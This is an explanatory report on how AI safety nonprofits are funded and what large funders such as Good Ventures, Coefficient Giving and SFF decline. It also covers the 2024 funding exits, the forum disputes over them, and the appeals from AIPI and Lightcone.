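# AI safety fundraising appeals as evidence of what large funders decline

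## Who funds AI safety, and the ways a project ends up without a grant

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some people in the field work at AI companies and universities, and many work at nonprofits that do research, train newcomers, advise governments or campaign. These nonprofits rely mostly on donations. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a field that began with money from a small group of private donors and has stayed close to its major donors since.

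Between 2022 and 2026, many AI safety nonprofits published appeals for donations, usually in a forum post, on a crowdfunding page or on their own website. Many said they were asking because a large funder had refused them, had stopped funding their kind of work, or could no longer pay. A large funder here means an institution or very rich donor that gives millions of dollars a year to AI safety through a formal process. Donors and commentators have since treated these statements as evidence of which kinds of work large funders leave unfunded. How much an appeal can show depends on how those funders make decisions and on how many different events an applicant can describe as "we could not get funding".

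### The large funders and how they decide

Most of the money comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which relies on a separate organisation to find and judge grants. That organisation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving. It changed its name to distinguish itself from Good Ventures and attract other donors, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, an AI news publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. A project can therefore miss out on a grant because Coefficient Giving's staff do not recommend it, or because Good Ventures will not fund a kind of work that the staff like.

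Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for AI governance work describes how its staff assessed applications. Applicants first filled in a short form, which was supposed to take an hour at most. Staff judged it mainly on whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, what the applicants had done before, and how good their strategic judgement seemed. They looked more closely at budget, downside risks and scale in the full application. First grants usually ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. Applicants who needed less than that were supposed to try smaller funders first. Staff could also pass strong applications to more than 20 other philanthropists, each of whom gave far less than Open Philanthropy.

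The process has since become faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or offering money, reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, so an open application form is not the main way to get one.

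The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works differently. It recommends grants, which other bodies then pay, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method. A panel of "recommenders", twelve of them in 2025, evaluates the applications for Tallinn. For each applicant, a recommender enters a marginal utility function, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally falls, because the first $100,000 may pay for the one essential researcher and the fifth $100,000 for a nicer office. Tallinn enters similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, the recommenders debate and adjust their curves, and Tallinn can make some final changes himself.

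The organisers designed this system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the choice of recommenders matters a great deal. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, got a recommendation of $516,000 in 2025. The six recommenders on the main track accounted for $12,000 of it, and three others, on a special track about freedom and concentrated power, accounted for the remaining $504,000. With a different panel, Encode might have received very little. The organisers seem to accept this, since Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again because new recommenders join every year and may judge their projects differently. One refusal from SFF is therefore fairly weak evidence that the work is poor.

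Applications usually also have to pass a screen before they reach the panel. An applicant is guaranteed a place in the round only after receiving a "Speculation Grant", a faster grant that a separate group of trusted individuals approves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so recommenders will rarely have read a proposal that didn't receive one.

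The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) served applicants too small for either of these. It pooled gifts from many donors and was one of the funds run from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Most of its managers had other jobs in the field and read applications part-time. According to Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each.

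The LTFF once had close ties to Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder. The *EA Funds organisational update* announced that the LTFF's chair would step down and that EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair one of its funds while working at Open Philanthropy, partly to make small projects less dependent on a single funder. An early appeal that reports refusals from both funders may therefore reflect overlapping opinions.

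Appeals also mention two other funders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI policy and makes grants through its own programmes. The bulletin's table of funders omits it, so there is no comparable figure for its giving. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in early 2022 and ended that November, when FTX collapsed, so it never had a full year of giving.

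For the rest, the best available figures are these.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (2024: $168 million) | over $1 billion expected | technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to rich donors | $60 million | $350 million expected | AI safety, partly estimated | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
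| SFF | $34.9 million | $20–40 million expected | all causes, of which AI risk is the largest | Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2025, Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million expected | AI safety, partly estimated | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million expected | AI safety, estimated | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
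| LTFF | about $3 million a year | closed in August | a guess, as the fund had long posted no payout report | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

The bulletin gives its own, higher figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. On the bulletin's numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied a little under three quarters of the money in the table that year and will supply somewhat more than half in 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another, but these shares should be roughly right. For most of the period, a project that said "large funders will not support us" was in practice talking about Coefficient Giving, with SFF as the main alternative.

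Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its spending on technical safety research alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. A group that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2024 was competing for roughly a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so it might get a different answer today. It might also be turned down again, because Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, not money.

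### What changed in 2026

The LTFF closed on 11 August 2026. Its managers wanted to work on other things, and they did not want a new team to inherit a reputation that rested on the old team's judgement. They will still oversee the spending of up to three quarters of the remaining balance, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that uses SFF's method and also has money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The rest is seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which launched the same day, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page.

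The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million to start with. Lundin expects most grants to be under $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000, and anyone can apply at any time. Lundin argues that money is about to become plentiful while organisations able to use it remain scarce, and that whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000. Lundin is using this argument to raise money, so it is itself a kind of appeal, though Coefficient Giving's staff also write that the field has more promising projects than people.

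Small donors lost a second channel at about the same time. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which advises ordinary donors, had relied on these two funds alone for its recommendations on catastrophic risk. It approached eight replacements for evaluation and found one ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Until its next evaluations in early 2027, small donors have fewer independently vetted AI safety funds to choose from, and may well turn to fundraising appeals instead.

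Staff of the AI company Anthropic have also promised money. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in January that other employees had committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company has promised to match them. Most of this money has not yet been given, and Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

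Public records do show political giving. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates' campaigns, by Transformer's count of federal filings. Gifts to charities will be harder to follow, because Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can direct grants without being named. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a company-owned fund that might make large donations to nonprofits.

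It is unclear which safety groups the staff money will reach. Transformer expects groups that test models or do alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to do well, and thinks it reasonable to suspect that groups wanting to halt AI development will get little. If so, the money will not fill every funding gap that appeals describe.

### What "we could not get funding" can describe

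At least nine situations fit the phrase.

- The funder refuses on merit: it expects too little good from the work for the money. The proposal may still be decent, since Coefficient Giving expects to go on declining good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.
- The funder refuses for other reasons, such as reputation, politics, a conflict of interest or a lack of staff time, whatever it thinks of the work. At the LTFF, the legal trouble that unusual grants caused its host charity, for instance grants to for-profit companies or for work close to policy advocacy, influenced what its lead manager was willing to consider.
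- The funder makes an exit, meaning that it stops supporting a whole kind of work, often with a last "exit grant". Good Ventures did this in 2024 to several areas at once, among them research on whether digital minds could matter morally.
- An evaluator recuses himself or herself because of ties to the applicant, and the applicant may lose the judge who knows it best. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, has met this problem at SFF.
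- The applicant has the wrong legal form. SFF cannot recommend money for an independent researcher who has no "fiscal sponsor", a registered charity that receives the grant on the researcher's behalf, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains.
- The funder no longer exists. Nonprofits that had counted on promised grants from the FTX Future Fund lost them in November 2022, and some later had to deal with demands to return money they had already received.
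- The funder gives, but less than the group could use. SFF's recommenders put Timaeus, a small research nonprofit, down for $276,000 in 2025 and would have added $450,000 if the round had had $15 million more to spend, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).
- The group never applied, or applied too late. Anyone who missed SFF's deadline of 22 April 2026 for its main round had to wait for a later one.
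- The group turns money down to stay independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes nothing from AI companies or their executives, and told Transformer that it had declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

SFF now attaches conditions to many of its partial grants. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only in proportion to what a group raises from others. There were 29 of these, worth about $8.8 million. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got a recommendation of $919,000, of which it had already received $200,000. The other $719,000 was pledged at 25 cents per outside dollar, so FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million elsewhere by 30 September 2026 to collect all of it. Applicants choose the rate and the deadline, and accepting a pledge raises their score in the grant process. A large funder's backing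 therefore gives these groups a strong reason to ask the public for money.

Refusals and funders' exits are some evidence of what funders decline. A missed deadline is almost no evidence, and a gift that a group turned down shows only that money was available. A group that says only that it lacks funding could be in any of these situations, and even the applicant often does not know which kind of refusal it received.

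### Why people read appeals as evidence

Nobody outside the funders can look up who was refused, because the public databases list only grants made. Coefficient Giving's database showed 226 AI safety grants for 2025 by the bulletin's count, and there were also unpublished grants whose total is unknown. SFF's announcement names most of the groups that got a recommendation and none of the others. A project missing from both lists may have been refused, may never have applied, or may have an unpublished grant.

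Applicants often know little about why a funder declined them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no feedback to applicants it does not recommend. Open Philanthropy's staff told applicants to the AI governance call not to expect comments on most first-stage forms, because they wanted to answer quickly and focus on the most promising proposals. The reason an appeal gives for a refusal may therefore come from a conversation with a grantmaker, from what happened to similar groups, or from a guess.

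Funders have reasons to say little about refusals. Explaining every one takes time that staff could spend on the next application, and a published refusal could put other donors off a small organisation that was merely unlucky. SFF lets its recommenders share their own notes from the process but asks them to respect applicants' privacy. It also marks recommendations that one or more recommenders publicly opposed, but the two projects marked in 2025, Zig Zag Technology and Ovelle Bio, were funded anyway. Its list of what the panel would have funded with a bigger budget comes closer to a record of unmet need than anything else the large funders publish, but it includes only groups the panel wanted to give more money.

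Lundin plans for the Transformative AI Fund to publish more than the LTFF did in its last years, with quarterly reports and written reasons for a sample of grants. These too will cover the projects the fund chose to support.

Fundraising appeals are among the few public documents that name a funder that declined, date the decision and state the size of the shortfall. They are written by people seeking money, who have an incentive to say that the funder was worried about its reputation rather than that it thought their work was weak. Such an account of a shortfall and its cause is a self-reported gap. It is much more credible when a member of the funder's staff confirms it in the comments, or when a grant record shows that the support ended when the appeal says it did.

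## Digital minds and right-of-centre AI policy: what Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures announced some of its refusals itself, so outsiders do not have to rely only on what disappointed applicants wrote. In June 2024 it said it would stop funding several areas of work. This affected at least two AI topics, research on digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious or whose interests might matter morally) and AI policy work by right-of-centre groups in the United States. Good Ventures loosened both restrictions in October 2025.

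### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures wrote that it would "exit a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes for now. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, later estimated that Good Ventures granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If that is right, the exits were worth less than $30 million a year across all causes, including animal welfare.

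The foundation said it had grown too fast. Each new cause took "significant time and energy" from its leaders, and it now wanted fewer strategies, ones those leaders felt "more bought in" to. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Good Ventures had made it, not Open Philanthropy's staff. It also admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. Taken at face value, this means the foundation withdrew for reasons other than merit. But foundations have reason to be kind to groups they are dropping, and leaders who feel less "bought in" to a kind of work may think less of it.

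On 14 June, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He apologised to the grantees and said that Good Ventures did not plan to fund, for example, research on the potential "moral patienthood" of digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have interests that count for their own sake. He described this as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore, so Good Ventures was mainly declining to enter a field. Berger asked other donors interested in it to get in touch. He also warned that his staff would set a higher bar for any grant likely to use up Good Ventures' limited attention.

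Neither organisation published a list of the areas. When a reader asked for one, another commenter offered wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing. The commenter thought this list was nearly complete for animals but knew less about other fields. Someone else replied that Good Ventures was also leaving, or not entering, some areas "on the AI side", but did not name them. Nobody in this exchange mentioned right-of-centre policy. A group working on AI therefore could not tell from the announcement whether it had lost its largest potential funder.

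### Moskovitz's reasons

Dustin Moskovitz answered critics at length in the comments under Berger's post. The forum now shows those comments as anonymous, but it is fairly safe to attribute them to him, because people replying call the writer Dustin and the writer links to an essay of his own that Good Ventures lists as Moskovitz's. He asked people to quote him rather than paraphrase, because he felt that readers kept interpreting everything he wrote as a worry about public relations.

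His main complaint in *An update from Good Ventures* was about resources other than money. He wrote that "Energy, attention, stress, political influence" were "more finite than capital". Nearly every area the foundation funded took some of his energy, and he found this harder where he lacked conviction. His national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it. After long thought, he was still not persuaded that insect welfare should take money from work on chickens, cows or pigs. He had deferred to others on such questions "until it became too much". He described the cuts as falling around the intersection of "low conviction + highest pain potential".

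Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money paid for. He had once proposed giving a lump sum to an independent body that would choose its own grants, so that critics could not blame Good Ventures for them. His team told him this was naive. As an example, he cited a 2019 grant from Good Ventures to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. He wrote that people in the city still held this against the foundation, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin. He no longer wanted to see someone he loathed on a stage "only to discover I paid for the platform".

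He said he had tried a more selective policy, which might have avoided some of this. It failed because he could not tell, when grants came up for approval, which would later cause trouble. He did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement on this either.

He was more sympathetic to digital minds than the policy suggests. He considered them "within the circle of moral concern", thought the field needed little money at this stage, and hoped for a funder who would also take on the intellectual and communications work. He thought AI safety was already more than enough for his own foundation. In an earlier comment, he had written that digital minds research might encourage the idea that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took that comment back, saying readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with.

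Several people doubted that cutting these areas would protect anyone's reputation. One pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism over the previous year concerned AI risk and FTX, and that Good Ventures was still funding work on AI risk. Another argued that the donors who took over the abandoned areas might well be less careful about publicity than Good Ventures. Moskovitz told the first that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, but agreed that a lot of negative attention would continue.

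He refused to explain individual decisions, writing that any further detail would become "additional attack surface area" and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about every boundary. This is understandable, but applicants have to work out for themselves which side of a boundary they are on.

One reason to believe his explanation is that it did not help his standing with the people he was addressing. He told an audience that cares a great deal about expected value that he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than go on as before. Merit may also have played a part, since his doubts about insects are a judgement of merit, even if he was open to changing his mind. Digital minds research is a clearer example of a refusal for other reasons, because he thought the subject mattered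 and wanted someone else to fund it.

### Habryka's objections

Habryka was the most persistent critic in the thread. He wrote that he thought the grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were, taken together, "quite bad for the world". He was far from neutral, since Lightcone had lost support, but some of his points prompted admissions from the other side.

Habryka argued that the announcement had misdescribed the policy. If Good Ventures had only left certain areas, he reasoned, a group working in one of them should still have been able to get money for AI safety work. Instead, he said, Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions", so one part of a group's work, or the people it associated with, could make it ineligible for any funding. As evidence he cited an email he had received, what he had heard privately, and that Lightcone still could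 not get a grant even though it worked on AI safety.

Moskovitz largely conceded this. He replied that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" because he could not know all the grantees. The rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning, did much to start the field of AI safety. Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). He was openly turning down work for reasons other than the good he expected from it.

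Habryka also worried that the policy would discourage much more than it excluded. He wrote that people studied digital minds because of their views about how AI would develop, and that if a funder ruled out their subject, others would learn to avoid strange questions and unwelcome answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave an example of why the subject might matter for safety. Developers might one day offer to pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, and would then need to know what those systems want, if they want anything. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that an AI would believe such an offer, since its developers could easily be tricking it.

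Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it. He relied on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, which he assumed was better than his own, so his concession adds little independent evidence of the effect's size.

Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about how work on unusual subjects affected other donors. Habryka believed it had drawn in Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Jed McCaleb (who is behind the Navigation Fund, a foundation). Moskovitz found that hard to believe, and suspected that these subjects were making the movement less attractive to donors in general. Neither offered evidence beyond his own impressions. Another commenter was optimistic about the change, arguing that projects do better with a donor who fully believes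 in them and that the best abandoned projects would probably find one.

Berger stayed closer to the official statement, but he confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy "to weigh the costs and benefits" and that his staff would face more constraints. Habryka predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger appears to have agreed with "non-trivial" in a reply.

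### The dispute over right-of-centre policy work

Later in 2024 Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party, but said he was partly speculating. If he was right, AI policy groups that wanted to work with Republicans risked losing their main source of money, which could make AI safety a partisan cause.

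Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, replied on 14 November to this and other criticisms, including the charge that his employer protected AI companies. He wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that almost all the American work his organisation funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He thought work aimed at conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected", and said his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects "to several funders".

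A commenter named Jason noticed that the sentence about funders did not mention Good Ventures, and asked whether readers should infer anything from the omission. He said people planning their careers needed to know whether the dominant funder was closed to them, since some of them might do better to take a well-paid job and donate. He did not object to a donor declining work that conflicted with its values.

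Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but were very different from the blanket refusal Habryka had described. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, but the thread contains no answer.

Muehlhauser also argued that the restriction should not matter much. He said that other donors were willing to pay, with "millions (maybe tens of millions)" available, and that his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend "despite years of searching". He added that Good Ventures directly funded groups that worked with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place people in policy jobs. He was in a good position to know this, but he did not name any right-of-centre group that another donor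 had paid for.

Habryka disagreed, estimating that about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser had written that the other donors turned down most of the recommendations they received, so a project Good Ventures would not consider was likely to go unfunded. Muehlhauser answered that the 95% figure was wrong, especially for his own team, and pointed to a large pooled fund as a counterexample. Habryka calculated that the fund came to about $10 million a year after splitting the credit. It would take three projects of that size each year to bring Good Ventures' share down to 95%.

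His arithmetic is reasonable for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but he conceded that the share might be "substantially lower" in AI governance and policy, where he could see much less. Only that area bears on right-of-centre AI groups, and Muehlhauser had inside knowledge of it.

Habryka also did not believe that good projects were scarce. He thought Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had cut it off from most of the people who could run them. He knew of one or two such projects that had found funding, and believed Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had simply thought those projects were weak. Both accounts may be partly true. A conservative policy expert who expects the largest funder to say no may never write a proposal, and Muehlhauser's search would then find few good proposals even though capable people existed.

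A separate forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, brought the same argument to a wider group. One reply to Habryka's claim consisted of three words, "This is false." Others looked for grants that would disprove it, and found these:

- a grant to Civita, a Norwegian think tank, to build conservative support for foreign aid
- three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, which began as an offshoot of the American libertarian movement and is now closer to the centre
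- a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to a centre at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC.

These show that Open Philanthropy had been willing to fund groups on the right. They provide very little evidence about AI policy in the United States after June 2024, which is what Habryka had in mind.

One participant gave a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants to OpenAI's GPT-o1-preview and reported that no public grant seemed to contradict Habryka. The participant admitted this was a rough test. When someone asked for left-of-centre grants as a comparison, the model's answers were also unconvincing. For example, it seemed to count global health and animal advocacy as left-wing. If few of the grants were openly partisan in either direction, the absence of right-wing ones is weaker evidence than it seems. The spreadsheet also excluded unpublished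 grants.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a Washington think tank that works on technology policy. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* records a $552,500 grant to FAI for policy research and advocacy meant to improve AI safety. By the end of 2024, Benjamin Todd was naming FAI as an example of the Republican-leaning think tanks that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Open Philanthropy's staff had already judged FAI's AI work worth funding, so if Todd was right, the quality of that work is unlikely to explain the change. The grant also shows that Habryka's "even slightly right of center" was too strong as a description of the staff's own preferences.

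### What the affected groups reported

The author of the thread on lost funding had asked organisations to come forward because knowledge of the cuts was scattered. Few did, and most of those worked on animals. Their answers were specific:

| Group | What it reported losing | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit | funding for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and probably for digital sentience | the Navigation Fund for insects, through 2026; for digital sentience, some money but no long-term commitment |
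| Shrimp Welfare Project | a funder that supplied 80–90% of its income, with the last grant due to end in late 2025 | the Navigation Fund, for about one more year |
| Arthropoda Foundation, set up to help scientists who study insect welfare | Open Philanthropy's support for those scientists | only part of the money |
| Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers | eligibility, after Open Philanthropy stopped making community-building grants aimed at minors | nothing yet |

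Rethink Priorities is the only one of these groups that reported a loss for digital minds, and its representative called that part a "speculative estimation". The caveat fits Berger's description of digital minds as a new area, since a group cannot easily prove that it lost a grant nobody had yet promised.

The thread also included groups for which the exit explains little. A representative of Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, wrote that Manifund and two related organisations had never received money from Open Philanthropy. He thought the funder had at first found them too hard to understand, and speculated that their choice of conference speakers had later made them look like a reputational risk. Good Ventures therefore had no funding to withdraw. At most it refused them money, and the reasons given are the representative's guesses.

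The animal groups did recover much of the money. The Navigation Fund also filled the gap at Wild Animal Initiative through 2026. It replaced Good Ventures at several groups at once, which gave them time but left them dependent on a single funder again. Rethink Priorities was worried about this, since interest for the next year or two did not amount to sustained support.

### The late-2024 list of excluded categories

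The fullest list of what Good Ventures would not fund came from an outsider, Benjamin Todd, who had just served as a recommender for SFF. In that role he saw many of the applicants whom Good Ventures had stopped supporting. In December, Todd (2024) sorted them into his own categories in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* and told donors to look for gaps in those categories. The first four rows below cover work that he said Good Ventures had "recently stopped funding", and the rest cover work that he said it was not funding, or not funding fully.

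| Category | Todd's example | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Good Ventures' choice, which Muehlhauser confirmed for some kinds of advocacy |
| "Post-alignment" causes | digital sentience, regulating explosive economic growth | Good Ventures' choice, which Berger confirmed for digital minds |
| The rationality community | LessWrong and Lightcone, among others | Good Ventures' choice, in line with Moskovitz's comments |
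| High-school outreach | Non-Trivial | probably the policy on minors that Leaf reported |
| Many think tanks outside the US | more than 20 groups | the groups do not want to appear under American influence |
| Technical safety nonprofits | FAR AI | Good Ventures funds them, but probably too little, partly because Open Philanthropy struggled to hire staff |
| Political campaigns | none | foundations cannot contribute to them |
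| Work below Open Philanthropy's bar | most agent foundations research, a mathematical branch of AI safety | merit |
| Nuclear security | none | on average less cost-effective than AI work |

Only the first four rows describe the 2024 exits. Someone at the funder had confirmed at least part of the policy for each of the first three, but the best evidence for the fourth, high schools, is a grantee's report. The remaining rows mix legal limits, staff shortages, ordinary judgements of quality and decisions by the groups themselves, so the table as a whole is not a list of good projects that Good Ventures was too nervous to fund. Todd did not claim that it was. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was "not infallible" and that some of the work below its bar might still deserve money.

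Todd guessed that groups in these categories could recently get only about 25% of the philanthropic money in AI safety. He also estimated that, in SFF's latest round, they had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar to get funded. He did not publish a calculation for either number. Both are the impressions of someone well placed to judge, who was also trying to persuade donors to give.

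SFF's spending suggests that the funding pressure was real. Its round distributed more than $19 million, against an initial target of $5–15 million, and its recommenders still wanted to give more to some groups. One reader replied that Todd's argument had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so they could donate sooner. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years.

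### The AI Policy Institute's appeal

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) does the kind of AI policy work this dispute was about. It commissions polls on AI, briefs members of Congress and talks to the press about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It courts both parties and does not present itself as right-of-centre. Its president, Mark Beall, was the Pentagon's director for AI policy, and its communications director previously worked for a Democratic senator.

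In its 2026 appeal on Manifund, the AI Policy Institute reported receiving about $2.3 million for its charitable work over the previous 12 months. SFF gave $1.635 million of this, with $200,000 as a Speculation Grant and $1.435 million through the main process, and individual donors gave the rest. The institute did not mention Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving.

The appeal gives no basis for reading that silence as a sign of refusal, even though SFF was the main alternative for groups that Good Ventures would not support. AIPI did not complain about any funder.

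AIPI's shortfall also comes from growth and not from a lost grant, so its appeal is close to worthless as evidence of what large funders decline. The institute spent $1.12 million on its charitable work in 2025 and had about $1.8 million in hand when it wrote the appeal. Its base budget for 2026 was $3.87 million, nearly three and a half times its 2025 spending, which left about $2 million to raise. It warned that without the money it would have to "curtail" its research, polling and education. On its own figures, if it had raised nothing more, it would have had to abandon most of the planned expansion but could have kept spending at the 2025 level through 2026. A donor may well think the expansion worth paying for. AIPI claims "substantial credit" for a sizeable part of a shift in Congress, where more than 30 members began to discuss the most advanced forms of AI seriously.

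### The reopening of October 2025

Moskovitz had hoped that someone else would fund work on digital minds, and within a year three other funders had. They started before Good Ventures reversed its position. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures announced a joint programme in *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities*, offering research fellowships, fellowships for people changing career, and grants for applied projects. The announcement noted that 22 of the 123 pages of Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models were about the models' potential moral patienthood.

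On 1 October 2025 Berger commented under his original post that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy projects, along with a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects. It would judge these case by case for the time being. Berger did not mention the rationality community or work with high-school students.

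The phrase "a wider range" implies that Good Ventures had been restricting right-of-centre AI work, as Habryka said, but had still been willing to consider some of it, as Muehlhauser said. Berger gave no reason for the change and played down its importance. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

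Later events give some support for this. Coefficient Giving reported that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. For digital minds, Longview ran another call for proposals in 2026, which closed on 24 July and covered the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems. But that call continued a programme that began before the reopening, so it cannot show that Good Ventures' decision made a difference.

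The change's effect on right-of-centre groups is less clear. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to oversee its work on American AI policy. He had been co-head of the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank, and his appointment is little evidence of how Coefficient Giving will treat conservative applicants.

Good Ventures' withdrawal may have hurt FAI, the think tank on Todd's list, but it did not stop the organisation growing. In March 2026 FAI launched FAI Action, a sister organisation for advocacy on energy and AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) reports seven new staff and fellows and a coming move to a bigger headquarters on Capitol Hill. FAI had other backers, including Arnold Ventures.

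The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) names Coefficient Giving on its *About Us* page among the major philanthropic supporters it has had. Because it uses that name, the page must date from November 2025 or later. But it doesn't give the dates or amounts of the gifts, so the entry may refer only to the earlier $552,500. A grant to FAI or a similar group, recommended after October 2025 and paid by Good Ventures, would be much better evidence that the reopening had changed who gets money.

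## Lightcone Infrastructure: a forum, a conference campus and community work

The reopening Berger announced in October 2025 left out the rationality community, whose main website and meeting place belong to Lightcone Infrastructure. Two months later, Lightcone wrote that Coefficient Giving still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to it.

Lightcone has appealed to the public at least three times since 2023. In the two longest appeals, from late 2024 and December 2025, Habryka explained why each of his earlier funders had stopped paying or now paid less. Outsiders can check a good part of his account against grant records and the public comments of a grantmaker who worked on Lightcone's grants.

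### What Lightcone runs

LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning, science and, above all, AI. Habryka's team revived it around 2017, after it had fallen into neglect. He estimated in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's late 2024 appeal, that the site received about 20 million views a year from around 3 million people. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical alignment research. Habryka says that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong never appears anywhere else.

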